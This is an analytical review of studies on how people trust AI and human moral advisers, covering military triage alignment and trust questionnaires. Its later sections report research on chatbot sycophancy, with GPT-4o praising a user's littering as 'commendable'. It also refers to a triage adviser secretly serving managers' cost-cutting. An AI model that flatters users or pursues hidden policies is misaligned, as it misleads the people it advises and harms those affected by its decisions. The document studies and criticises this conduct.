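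For each decision, operators had 30 seconds to choose one of three options. In one rescue example, the operator could fly to a place with an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 or a 48% chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to save anyone, but it saves about 28 people on average, while each of the others saves about 44. So operators can reasonably disagree, depending on whether they want to be fairly sure of saving someone or to save as many people as possible on average.

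Every participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert, in random order. Both experts gave advice of equal quality. Half of the advice favoured the option most likely to succeed, half favoured the one with the best average result, and none was clearly bad. For some participants, the expert recommended an option (human in the loop). For others, the expert chose an option and the participant could veto it (human on the loop). Tolmeijer and colleagues told each participant that he or she had final responsibility.

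| Measure | Human expert | AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Average number of people choosing "does not fit", per performance item | 20.5 | 10.6 |
| Average number of people choosing "does not fit", per moral item | 44.5 | 120.8 |
| Moral responsibility for the harm (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.64 |
| Switched to another option, decision 1 | 50% | 52% |
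| Switched to another option, decision 2 | 49% | 55% |
| Switched to another option, decision 3 | 46% | 39% |
| Switched to another option, decision 4 | 43% | 38% |

Participants rated the AI as more capable and the human as more moral. The two gaps were about the same size in points, but moral ratings varied more from person to person, so the capability gap was larger relative to the variation in ratings. Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to trust or reliance. This may be because the two arrangements were similar. In both, participants saw the expert's choice and had to pick another option to reject it.

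Participants held the AI much less responsible than the human expert, but held themselves equally responsible whichever expert they had. They rated the responsibility of the AI's programmer at 3.69 and its seller at 3.81, so some of the responsibility seems to have moved to the people behind the AI, where Duenser and Douglas say it belongs. But Tolmeijer and colleagues did not ask about anyone behind the human expert, such as an instructor or commanding officer, whom participants might also have held partly responsible.

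People trusted the AI's morals less than the human expert's, but they did not rely on the AI less. They switched away from the two experts about equally often at first, and slightly less often from the AI in the last two decisions. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that trust in the AI's abilities outweighed doubts about its morals. The difference in the last two decisions is weak evidence for this, because the reported test results don't fit the percentages well. The paper reports a six-point gap on the second decision as not significant but a five-point gap on the fourth as highly significant. People may also switch for reasons other than distrust. An operator who wanted the surest rescue would overrule any expert who advised a riskier attempt to save more people.

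The experiment had other limits. The AI was simulated and never made a bad recommendation, so the results offer little evidence about how people react when an adviser gets something badly wrong. Since the two experts performed equally well, the differences in trust probably reflect what people already believed about humans and machines. Participants also rated both experts side by side at the end, which may have encouraged them to look for differences between them.

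The statistical tests of trust treat each person's two ratings as coming from different people. This usually makes a difference harder to detect if people who rate one expert highly also tend to rate the other highly, so it probably didn't create the main results. A paired test would still have measured them better.

### What a low moral trust score means

The AI's moral trust score of 4.46 was lower than the human expert's but above the middle of the scale, so the people who rated the AI's morals did not, on average, think them bad. However, about 28% of participants declined to rate the AI on the typical moral item, compared with about 10% for the human expert.

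A low average could therefore mean that people distrust the AI's morals or that they think a machine has no morals to trust, and the scoring rule makes these hard to tell apart. If a hundred people rate an adviser's sincerity and thirty of them choose "does not fit" because they find the question absurd, their answers are excluded, and the average covers only the seventy who think a machine can be sincere. Without that option, some of the thirty might choose 0 to register their objection, and the average would fall although nobody's opinion had changed.

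Something like this may have affected the result. The published test includes a moral trust score for the AI from all 428 participants, but anyone who rejected all eight moral items would have no ratings to average. Tolmeijer and colleagues do not explain how they scored such people. The AI's moral scores also varied much more than the human's (standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.17), as expected if some people had received zeros. If so, 4.46 understates how much moral trust the other participants had in the AI.

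Rejected items also complicate the finding that people trusted the AI more overall (5.36 versus 5.11). If performance and moral trust counted equally, the AI expert would score 5.06 and the human expert 5.08. The AI's lead probably comes largely from the moral questions that people refused to answer about it, as in the example of the nurse.

Some people may have chosen "does not fit" because they knew too little about an expert they had met for a few minutes. That reason would apply equally to the human expert, so the 10% who rejected the typical moral item for the human give a rough idea of how common it was. The other 18 percentage points probably have more to do with the AI being a machine. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* supports this reading. Participants in that study generally saw less moral agency in an AI driver than in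 a human one, perhaps because they thought the AI could only do what its programmers had told it to do.

These explanations call for different responses. If people think an adviser is insincere, a developer might win them over by showing that it gives the same advice when nobody is checking. This would not persuade someone who thinks software cannot be sincere. That person would need to know who set the adviser's priorities and who will answer for its mistakes. Researchers could learn more by reporting how many people reject each item alongside the average, and by asking them why.

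### When the advice itself changes trust

Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, tested whether trust depends on what an adviser recommends. Participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine with four miners on board. A repairman could let it crash, killing all four, or switch it to a side rail, killing one miner working there. He asked either a human or a robot assistant for an opinion, and the assistant advised either switching the train or leaving it alone.

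People trusted both the human and the robot assistant more when it advised switching the train. On the MDMT's scale from 0 to 7, moral trust averaged 4.41 for advice to act and 3.80 for advice not to. Moral trust was also higher in the human (4.55) than in the robot (3.66), whatever the advice. Other experiments have found that people distrust advisers who recommend sacrificing someone for a better overall result, so this preference for action may not hold in every dilemma.

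The advice affected performance trust even more than moral trust:

| Performance trust | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Advised switching the train | 4.66 | 5.15 |
| Advised leaving it alone | 4.19 | 3.86 |

Nothing in the story showed that one assistant was more skilled than another. Participants seem to have judged ability partly by whether they agreed with the recommendation, and more so for the robot. They may have thought that a capable machine would judge four deaths to be worse than one. Treating performance trust as a purely technical judgement is therefore a problem, because a person may rate an adviser as incompetent when they really object to its ethics.

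Starr and colleagues also asked how much blame the assistant deserved, from 0 to 10. The robot received more blame than the human, particularly for advising the repairman to do nothing (5.26 compared with 3.39). But the analysis excluded the 38.9% of people who read about the robot and rejected the idea of blaming it, so their refusal cannot explain the lower moral trust in the robot. After further exclusions, each of the four conditions had between 71 and 77 people. The results therefore describe only people who accepted the idea of blaming a robot, and they may trust robots differently from everyone else.

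### Inferring morality from intelligence

People may also judge an adviser's morals by its ability. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants. In several of them, participants read that experts had found an imaginary system named OmegaAI, or a man named Tom, to be very high or very low in intelligence. In others, a breakthrough in machine learning raised OmegaAI's intelligence from very low to superhuman, or a pill did the same for Tom. Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, even though they had learned nothing about its values.

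An intelligent machine might well know more about morality, so Myers and Everett separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence includes understanding moral norms and predicting which actions will cause harm, while motivation means wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were, but participants still thought that greater intelligence would improve both competence and motivation. After the breakthrough, their ratings of OmegaAI's moral motivation rose by about 1.75 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 0.8 for Tom. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about 2 points, to roughly the same level as trust in Tom, which hardly changed.

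In the last study, participants estimated how much the increase in intelligence would change each quality. Those who expected moral motivation to improve most also expected the largest rise in trust. Expected gains in moral competence did not predict a rise in trust once Myers and Everett took motivation into account. People evidently care about an adviser's motives as well as its knowledge, but they seem willing to guess those motives from its intelligence.

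This guess is risky. Myers and Everett compare it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goals. Some philosophers disagree because they think anyone who fully understands a moral reason is moved by it. Among current AI systems, more capable models tend to match human moral judgements better, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' safety training. If they are right, the guess will often be correct for now, but it could fail badly for a capable model whose developer skipped that training. Someone who reasoned this way would also have wrongly trusted the triage adviser in the hospital case, whose skill at estimating costs helped it carry out the managers' secret policy.

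The breakthrough studies may exaggerate the effect because they started with an AI of very low intelligence, and participants may have doubted that such a system could have any motives. But the effect also appeared when participants read about OmegaAI at only one level of intelligence, so the low starting point can't be the whole explanation. The findings are consistent with those of Tolmeijer and colleagues, whose participants thought the AI more capable than the human but less moral. People can expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral than a less intelligent one and still think it less moral than a person.

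In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, nearly all university students in Malaysia, and found a similar link between perceived intelligence and perceived morality. Respondents imagined asking a chatbot about personal dilemmas, such as a conflict between their religious beliefs and a choice they wanted to make. Those who thought chatbots more intelligent also thought them better at moral judgement, but were no more likely to see them as autonomous. This suggests that some people credit a chatbot with good moral judgement without seeing it as an agent with intentions. The survey can't show that perceived intelligence causes perceived morality, because people who like chatbots may rate them highly on both.

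### Applying moral rules and making moral decisions

An adviser can check whether people are following moral rules or help decide what the rules should be. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, compared reactions to AI in these two roles. In their first four experiments, participants read about a company that appointed either an AI system or a human to check that it was behaving ethically, for example by not using forced labour. People were somewhat more willing to buy athletic shoes from the company if an AI did the checking than if a human did (average ratings of 4.88 and 4.53 out of 7). The difference was larger for a bank, where people also rated how appropriate the arrangement was (5.24 compared with 4.21).

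Nyilasy and colleagues think that people prefer AI for this work because they believe it has no ulterior motives. In the bank study, participants suspected the human of ulterior motives much more than the AI (4.36 compared with 3.02). But the stories partly created this difference, because the executives in them earned more if profits rose. A further experiment tested the explanation by telling some participants that the AI or the human had previously put money before ethics. If suspicion of humans explained the preference for AI, this information should have removed that preference. The preference stayed about the same, but participants still suspected the human more, so the test was inconclusive.

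In the fifth experiment, 302 people rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). Some read that the company had already adopted outside rules on the treatment of workers and needed someone to apply them. They averaged 46.9, which is too close to the middle to show a clear preference. Others read that the company needed someone to decide what its rules should be. They averaged 34.5, which clearly favoured the human. People therefore accepted AI more readily for applying rules than for setting them, but did not prefer it to a human for either.

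Their explanations fit this pattern. When the task was to apply existing rules, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, and 33% said that moral matters need a human. When the task was to make the rules, the figures were 18% and 52%.

An AI's lack of bad motives is a weaker reason for moral trust than sincerity or good character. Someone might choose "does not fit" for "sincere" on the MDMT and still trust an AI to apply a rule fairly because it has no bonus to protect. The questionnaire would record little or no moral trust for that person, even though their reason is partly moral. The reason may also be a poor one, since the triage adviser had no bonus either but served managers who wanted to save money. Similarly, a company that wanted to evade its own labour rules could instruct its AI checker to overlook certain suppliers.

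Applying a rule can also require moral judgement. A checker may have to decide whether a supplier that keeps workers' passports "for safety" is using forced labour, and the written rule may not give a clear answer. Nyilasy and colleagues described the compliance role as consistent, routine work, so their results may not apply to cases like this.

### Tone at low and high stakes

The way an adviser talks can also affect moral trust, but the effect seems to depend on the stakes. In a study described in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China talk to a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was warm and used emojis with some participants, and was formal and efficient with others. It then gave advice on a dilemma that either involved some harm but no risk of death,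 or was a matter of life and death. It recommended either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause any harm.

Tone made little difference by itself. When the stakes were low, people tended to think the warm chatbot more capable of moral emotions such as concern, and they trusted it more. In life-and-death cases, they attributed more moral emotion to the formal chatbot. They also thought it had more moral agency, the ability to make deliberate choices and answer for them, especially when it recommended accepting one harm to prevent a worse one. Zhang suggests that people want care when the stakes are low, and clear reasoning and accountability when someone may die.

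Generalising from one kind of dilemma to another is therefore risky. A friendly manner might increase trust in a chatbot that advises on a quarrel between friends, but reduce it when the same chatbot advises on who gets a kidney. The participants were mostly young, urban and well educated, and each spoke to the chatbot only once. They may also have been reacting to the mismatch between a cheerful conversation and a sudden question about death. If so, a chatbot that became more serious as the stakes rose might do better than either version in the experiment.

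## Shared values as a ground for trust

People disagree about the right answers to many ethical questions, so they can't choose an adviser by counting its mistakes. In the Moment is based on the idea that they will instead trust an adviser that decides as they would.

Value alignment here means how closely an adviser's decisions or reasons match the values of the person it advises. Many AI researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean making AI systems act on human intentions and values in general. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues contrast their programme, In the Moment, with the usual alignment work, which looks for one fixed standard to suit everybody. In the Moment tries to build systems that people can adjust to a particular user and task.

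The idea that shared values are a ground for trust is reasonable in outline. Suppose a medic has to hand over twenty casualties to one of two equally skilled colleagues and won't be there to check what happens. The medic will probably prefer the colleague who sets priorities in the same way, because the other is more likely to make choices the medic thinks wrong. Turek hoped to measure this kind of match between a human and an algorithm with an alignment score, and to use the score to establish how much trust is appropriate. The score could cover risk tolerance, rule following and expertise as well as moral values.

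Sharing someone's values is a stricter requirement than integrity as Mayer and colleagues define it, which requires only that the trustee follow principles the trustor finds acceptable. A medic who would never treat casualties in order of arrival might still find it acceptable for a colleague to do so. To support the proposal, an experiment therefore has to show that people trust an adviser whose values closely match their own more than one whose values they find merely acceptable.

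### How In the Moment measures alignment

McVay leads the team that evaluates the programme's software. Its experiments use four attributes:

- **Merit focus** is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, for example by treating a victim before an attacker.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far a medic favours patients who are close to the medic's own military unit.
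- **Personal safety** is how far a medic puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is how far a medic goes looking for more casualties instead of treating the ones already found.

An invented medic can show how the experiment works.

1. The medic makes decisions in a set of test cases, which give a score on each attribute. This medic usually treats victims before attackers (high merit focus) but doesn't favour members of the unit (low affiliation focus).
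2. The researchers pick the target for the AI that best matches these scores, and another that matches them worst.
3. They show the medic decisions by an aligned system set to the best match, a misaligned system set to the worst match, and a baseline system that nobody has adjusted.
4. The medic rates how far they trust each decision-maker.
5. The medic chooses between the aligned system and the baseline as the one to delegate to.
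6. The researchers compare the medic's own decisions with those of each system to calculate an alignment score. They then test whether higher scores go with more trust and more delegation.

Shared values can be a ground for trust only if the software can be aligned with a given set of values. McVay and colleagues report that the aligned system matched its targets better than the baseline on all four attributes, and also when the target combined a real participant's four scores. The results held with different LLMs, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

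The attribute scores also have to reflect how people behave. McVay and colleagues had participants carry out triage in virtual reality, where they could move freely, and found that the earlier scores predicted behaviour such as the order in which people treated casualties and whom they evacuated. They do not report the sizes of these effects, so it is hard to know how well the scores predict behaviour.

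Four attributes can't cover everything a medic cares about. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* used an earlier list, drawn from previous research and interviews with triage experts. Even a well-chosen list could leave out the value that matters most to a particular medic, and a system that the medic had good reason to reject would then get a high alignment score.

### Results from 64 military medical staff

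McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. People trusted systems more when the alignment score was higher. The correlation was statistically significant both when the systems differed on a single attribute (r = .22) and when they differed on several (r = .23).

These relationships are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, so a correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest came from other things, such as how trusting each medic was in general, values outside the four attributes, and chance. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the better-aligned system would have the higher trust rating in about 57% of randomly chosen pairs of ratings.

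The delegation result looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which matches the programme's goal for its second phase. Each one-unit rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing it to 73%.

The two results are compatible because a very small difference in trust can decide a choice. Suppose one medic rates their trust in the aligned system at 6.2 and in the baseline at 6.0, a second gives 4.1 and 3.9, and a third gives 2.3 and 2.0. All three would choose the aligned system, even though the ratings vary far more between medics than between systems. The third medic trusts neither system and might refuse both if that were possible.

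The 85% figure therefore shows which of the two systems people prefer if they must delegate to one. They might still rather decide for themselves or delegate to a human colleague. The 256 choices also came from only 64 people.

The comparison may also have been unusually stark. McVay and colleagues found that the aligned and baseline systems differed by more than the typical variation in human participants' attribute scores. Two experienced medics are probably more alike than the two systems were, so matching a medic with the more similar of two colleagues might affect trust less than the experiment suggests.

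### The British trials

In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers kept merit focus and affiliation focus, and also looked at how much weight people gave to a patient's potential quality of life and to how long the patient might live. They first measured participants' own priorities, on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. An AI system then played a lead medic who either shared those priorities or did not, and participants decided whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate to them.

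Participants learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI. Their opinions of AI couldn't influence their answers, so any effect of alignment would be easier to see. But they could have taken the medic for a human being, with goodwill and a career to lose. The trials can therefore show whether people trust a colleague who shares their priorities, but not whether they would still trust that colleague after learning it was software.

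Dstl gave no results when it described the trials in March 2026. Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that the analysis was still under way.

### Sharing a decision and sharing the reasons for it

The alignment score used in In the Moment compares decisions, but two people can make the same decision for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study partly funded by DARPA, separated agreement on decisions from agreement on reasons. In the study, 121 people in the US and the UK completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting one value against another. Three chatbots answered every dilemma.

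One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion that would mean less time with one's children. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the three answers were roughly these:

- The adviser that shared both the decision and the reasons recommended keeping the family time, because being present is how a parent cares for children.
- The adviser that shared only the decision also recommended keeping the family time, but because it would leave the participant free for a bigger offer later.
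- The adviser that shared only the reasons recommended taking the promotion, because the extra money would help the participant care for the children in the long run.

Participants first chose which adviser they would want to ask about each dilemma. They then considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, and chose an adviser to consult or to act for them. They also decided whether an adviser should draft replies to friends who wanted advice. They could refuse all three advisers for any of the new tasks.

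| Choice | Shared decision and reasons | Shared decision only | Shared reasons only | Refused all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a dilemma | 31% | 29% | 40% | Not possible |
| Consult on a personal message | 41% | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| Consult on a decision about other people | 34% | 30% | 36% | 13% |
| Draft a reply to a friend | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| Send a personal message unaided | 34% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
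| Make a decision about other people | 32% | 34% | 34% | 40% |

The percentages for the three advisers leave out people who refused them all.

For the dilemmas, participants most often chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. This fits poorly with the idea that people want an adviser that decides as they would. The adviser that matched them in every way got 31% of the choices, slightly less than the third expected by chance.

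Participants chose the two advisers that agreed with their decision about equally often, even though the two gave different reasons, so it would be too simple to conclude that people care more about shared reasons than shared decisions. The opposing recommendation made the difference, at least when it came with reasons the participant shared. Park and colleagues suggest that people may go to an adviser for an alternative they hadn't considered. The study didn't include an adviser that disagreed about both the decision and the reasons, so it can't show whether people would welcome any dissenting opinion or only one that appeals to their own values.

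The word "opposing" is also a problem, because Park and colleagues never asked participants what they would do in each dilemma. They assumed that people would choose the option associated with the value they scored higher on in the questionnaire. But a devoted parent may well think the promotion is the right choice because the family needs the money. An adviser classed as sharing only that parent's reasons would then have shared the decision too. If many participants were like this, the 40% result would be much less surprising.

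When participants considered new tasks, the adviser that shared both decisions and reasons did 12.9 percentage points better against the one that shared only reasons than it had on the original dilemmas. This may be because people can ignore advice they dislike but have less control over a delegate. The study's design could also explain the change, since participants saw the advisers' answers to the original dilemmas but not to the new tasks.

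Refusals rose from 12% for consulting an adviser to 38% for letting one act. This comparison is fairer than the others because both questions covered the same six tasks. Those who would let an adviser act split almost evenly between the three, so shared values had no clear effect on whom people would delegate to. McVay and colleagues' participants, by contrast, strongly preferred the aligned system, but they had seen it decide cases of the kind they were delegating and had no option to refuse.

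People who held one value much more strongly than its rival were also more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. Of the third of participants with the strongest preferences, 41% wouldn't let any adviser draft a reply, compared with 16% of the third with the weakest. This finding is exploratory, but it suggests that the people for whom a developer could most easily identify a target might be the least interested in using the system.

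### Agreement and outcome-based advice

If people trust advisers who share their values, their trust in an AI should depend on what values they expect it to have. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) tested this in four studies with 2,604 people in the UK, comparing AI and human advisers that gave either outcome-based or rule-based advice.

The first study had 1,008 participants and used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In some, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas away from a room of patients and into a room with one soldier. In others, the death was the means of saving the rest, as when people hiding from enemy soldiers can stay hidden only if someone smothers a crying baby. The second study, with 1,030 participants, kept the dilemmas in which the death was the means and added choices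 between helping strangers and helping someone close. For example, an engineer had to decide whether to spend a week building houses for charity or spend it with her lonely mother, who was recovering from an operation.

Participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. They also trusted outcome-based advisers less than rule-based ones, except when the death was a side effect. In the second study, the gap in trust was about 0.3 standard deviations between human and AI advisers and about 0.4 between rule-based and outcome-based advisers.

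Much of the distrust of outcome-based advice seems to have been disagreement with it. Participants trusted outcome-based advisers more in dilemmas where the death was a side effect and about 70% favoured the sacrifice, and less in dilemmas where only 22% favoured helping strangers over someone close. Once Myers and Everett controlled for whether each participant agreed with the advice, the advantage of rule-based advisers shrank to about 0.1 standard deviations in the sacrifice dilemmas and disappeared in those about helping strangers. Agreement predicted trust much more strongly than the type of advice did, which is some of the best evidence for the proposal.

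Participants expected AI to favour the best total outcome. They were more surprised when an AI gave rule-based advice than when a human did. In the last study, 377 people read about a man who must kill one colleague at random to stop a bomb from killing the rest. They saw four anonymous advisers respond to three versions of the story, and 48.5% picked the adviser that always recommended killing as the one most likely to be an AI, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Participants most often picked the adviser that always refused as the human.

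This last study also shows that trust depends on more than agreement. One adviser changed its recommendation when the man in the story became a woman, but not when the number of people in danger rose from five to a thousand. Participants agreed with this adviser more than with the one that always recommended killing, but trusted it less. Here, agreement explained only about 1% of the variation in trust that the other factors did not explain. People may prefer an adviser whose principles they disagree with to one that is unpredictable.

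Agreement also seems to build less trust in an AI than in a human. After agreeing with a human's advice, participants tended to expect to agree with that person again. They were less ready to expect this of an AI, as though its good advice might have been luck. Developers who want people to trust an aligned system may therefore have to show them many of its decisions, as McVay and colleagues did. For the same reason, the British trials could overstate how readily medics would delegate to an AI. Had participants known that the "medic" was an AI, they might have attributed a good match to luck.

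All four studies used short written stories, and most measured trust with a single question. Participants never had to act on the advice.

### Prior beliefs about what the AI has found

People's values can influence how they react to an AI even when it only reports a pattern in data. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) describes three experiments with 804 people in total. In one story, an AI found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, it found that a judge was unusually likely to rule against companies in pollution cases. Liu and Moore expected the loan story to fit liberal intuitions about wrongdoing and the court story to fit conservative ones.

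In all three experiments, participants were more willing to act on the AI's finding when it suited their politics. This held when Liu and Moore controlled for how positive people were about AI in general. The effect on trust was less consistent. There was no clear effect in the first experiment. There was a clear one in the second, where each additional standard deviation of conservatism shifted the gap in trust between the two kinds of story by 0.2 standard deviations. In the third, there was an effect for stories about LGBTQ+ rights but no clear effect for those about the environment.

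In the third experiment, people who generally liked AI trusted the system more and thought it fairer, but were no more willing to suspend the judge or loan manager during an investigation. A person's opinion of AI may therefore predict what they say about a system better than their politics does, while their politics may better predict whether they will act on its findings.

These results go beyond the proposal in one respect, because whether a judge's rulings differ from the average is a factual question. An AI's error rate would be good evidence about how far to believe its answer. Someone who accepts the finding only when it suits their politics is relying on shared values where they should rely on evidence such as this. But people weren't necessarily being irrational. They may have accepted both statistical findings and thought only one was a sign of wrongdoing, since a judge could often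 rule against polluters because the polluters were usually at fault.

Liu and Moore had predicted that a match with their beliefs would affect conservatives more strongly, but it affected liberals more in the first two experiments. All three samples leaned left, with at most about a fifth of participants in each right of centre, so the studies are a poor basis for comparing the two groups.

### When agreement earns trust that an adviser doesn't deserve

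The main objection to the proposal is that people can trust an adviser for agreeing with them when it ought to disagree. This is a practical problem with chatbots because they tend to be sycophantic. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from research by Myra Cheng and colleagues. Someone asked whether they had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home because there were no bins. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o was that the person had done nothing wrong and that their intention to clean up was "commendable".

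In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with 2,000 Reddit posts in which the top-rated comment said that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

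The 2025 paper also reports two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and then read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

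Cheng and colleagues measured performance trust and moral trust with ten items from the second version of Malle and Ullman's questionnaire. The table gives the ratings for the flattering AI relative to those for the critical one.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
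| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Participants who talked to the flattering AI trusted it more and were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Some called it "objective" or "fair", and participants mentioned objectivity about as often for the flattering version as for the other. In the later paper, Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and again found that flattery made people less willing to take responsibility.

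The experiment with real conflicts is especially clear evidence that agreement can produce undeserved trust. The model's verdict was fixed before the participant typed anything, so it held no information about who was right. An ideally cautious participant would have trusted the two versions equally. The increase in trust was modest, a little under half a point on a scale from 0 to 7, but it followed a single conversation.

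The comparison lacked a neutral baseline, because the researchers had told the other version of the model to treat the user's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Some of the gap in trust may reflect distrust of a harsh model rather than extra trust in a flattering one. No one judged whether participants had really behaved badly in their own conflicts, so in some cases the flattering verdict may have been correct by chance.

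A friendly adviser may be able to earn as much moral trust by being honest as by flattering. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, half the participants read a response in the tone of a close friend and half read a more machine-like one. Cheng and colleagues' estimates imply that flattery raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the response was machine-like, but made almost no difference when it was friendly. This may not hold for people's own conflicts, because the second experiment, which studied those, didn't vary the tone.

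These results differ from those of Park and colleagues, whose participants preferred an adviser that recommended the opposite of what their values seemed to favour. Park and colleagues asked about choices that nobody had yet made, where both options were reasonable, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants were waiting to hear whether they had behaved badly. The results may differ because people welcome disagreement about what to do next more readily than criticism of what they have already done.

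### Competence and ethical limits

Defenders of value alignment can reply that an aligned adviser applies the values a user holds more generally, while a flatterer supports whatever the user has just done. For example, if a man who cares a great deal about honesty lied to his sister, an adviser that shared his values would tell him he was wrong. Myers and Everett similarly think moral advisers should help people apply their own principles better and not act as "AI-powered sycophants".

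This distinction is sound in theory but hard to build into software. Developers have to infer a person's values from answers and choices, which also reflect prejudices and mistakes. A medic might score high on affiliation focus out of considered loyalty to the unit, or out of a dislike of outsiders that they would be ashamed to admit. An AI that copied the medic's choices would behave the same way in both cases.

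Another reply is that nobody meant value alignment to replace competence or ethical limits. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as "AI beyond competence" and take experts as their models, and Turek wrote of matching the attributes of trusted humans. They also restrict the approach to difficult decisions with more than one right answer. On this view, an adviser must first be good at its job and rule out anything clearly wrong. The user's values then help it choose between the remaining options. If an army requires medics to treat enemy casualties, an aligned system may reflect a medic's view on which of two equally urgent patients comes first, but it may not leave an enemy casualty untreated just because the medic would.

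This reply answers the objection as long as someone other than the user checks the adviser's competence and sets the limits. Users are badly placed to do this themselves. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, performance trust rose about as much as moral trust, although both versions used the same model. Starr and colleagues' participants rated an assistant as more capable when it recommended the action that most people prefer. If agreement makes an adviser seem more competent, a user who says that it shares their values and is good at its job may be basing both claims on the same evidence.

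It is also not always clear which decisions have more than one right answer. Someone who has fallen out with a friend may sincerely think there are two sides to the story when everyone else thinks they should apologise. An adviser that left the matter to the user's values would then treat a clear case as a difficult one. People disagree about where the ethical limits lie, so the question of what makes trust deserved comes up again when someone has to set them.

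Finally, matching the medic's values does not ensure that the system respects the patient's. The medic decides whether to trust the system, but a casualty's survival depends on its decisions, and the casualty may have very different priorities. McVay and colleagues mention that the system could possibly be used to represent patients, by bringing their way of life and treatment priorities into medical decisions. This would partly address the problem, because it could help someone choose between two treatments for the same injury. But it couldn't settle which of two patients to treat first, since each would probably want to be first.

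## Asking people how far they trust

McVay and colleagues had medics rate how far they trusted each system, and Myers and Everett measured trust mostly with a single question. Researchers who use such ratings have to assume that they measure trust rather than something similar, such as liking an adviser or agreeing with it. This assumption is common. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires.

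Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found that researchers often failed to build a definition of trust into their experiments, so some may have measured something other than trust. For example, if participants lose nothing by following bad advice, their answers can hardly show whether they accept vulnerability.

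### What makes a trust questionnaire valid

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers usually ask people to rate several statements and average the answers. This makes sense only if the statements measure the same thing. Psychologists check this partly with Cronbach's alpha, a number that is close to 1 when people who agree strongly with one statement also tend to agree strongly with the others. They generally want at least 0.8. They also use factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying attitudes (factors) are needed to explain the correlations between answers. If the statements measure only trust, one factor should be enough.

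A scale can get consistent answers without measuring trust. Ten questions about how charming a chatbot is, for example, would have a high Cronbach's alpha. Scores on a trust scale should therefore correlate strongly with scores on other trust scales, and much less with liking, familiarity and mood. They should also respond to trustworthiness, so that people give an adviser lower scores after watching it fail.

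### Testing two general scales

The most widely used scale in research on trust in AI is older than modern AI. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and published it in a journal in 2000. Researchers now call it the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA). It has twelve statements, such as "The system is dependable", which people rate from 1 to 7. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database point out that Jian and colleagues tested words during development, and that it is unclear whether they ever tested the final statements.

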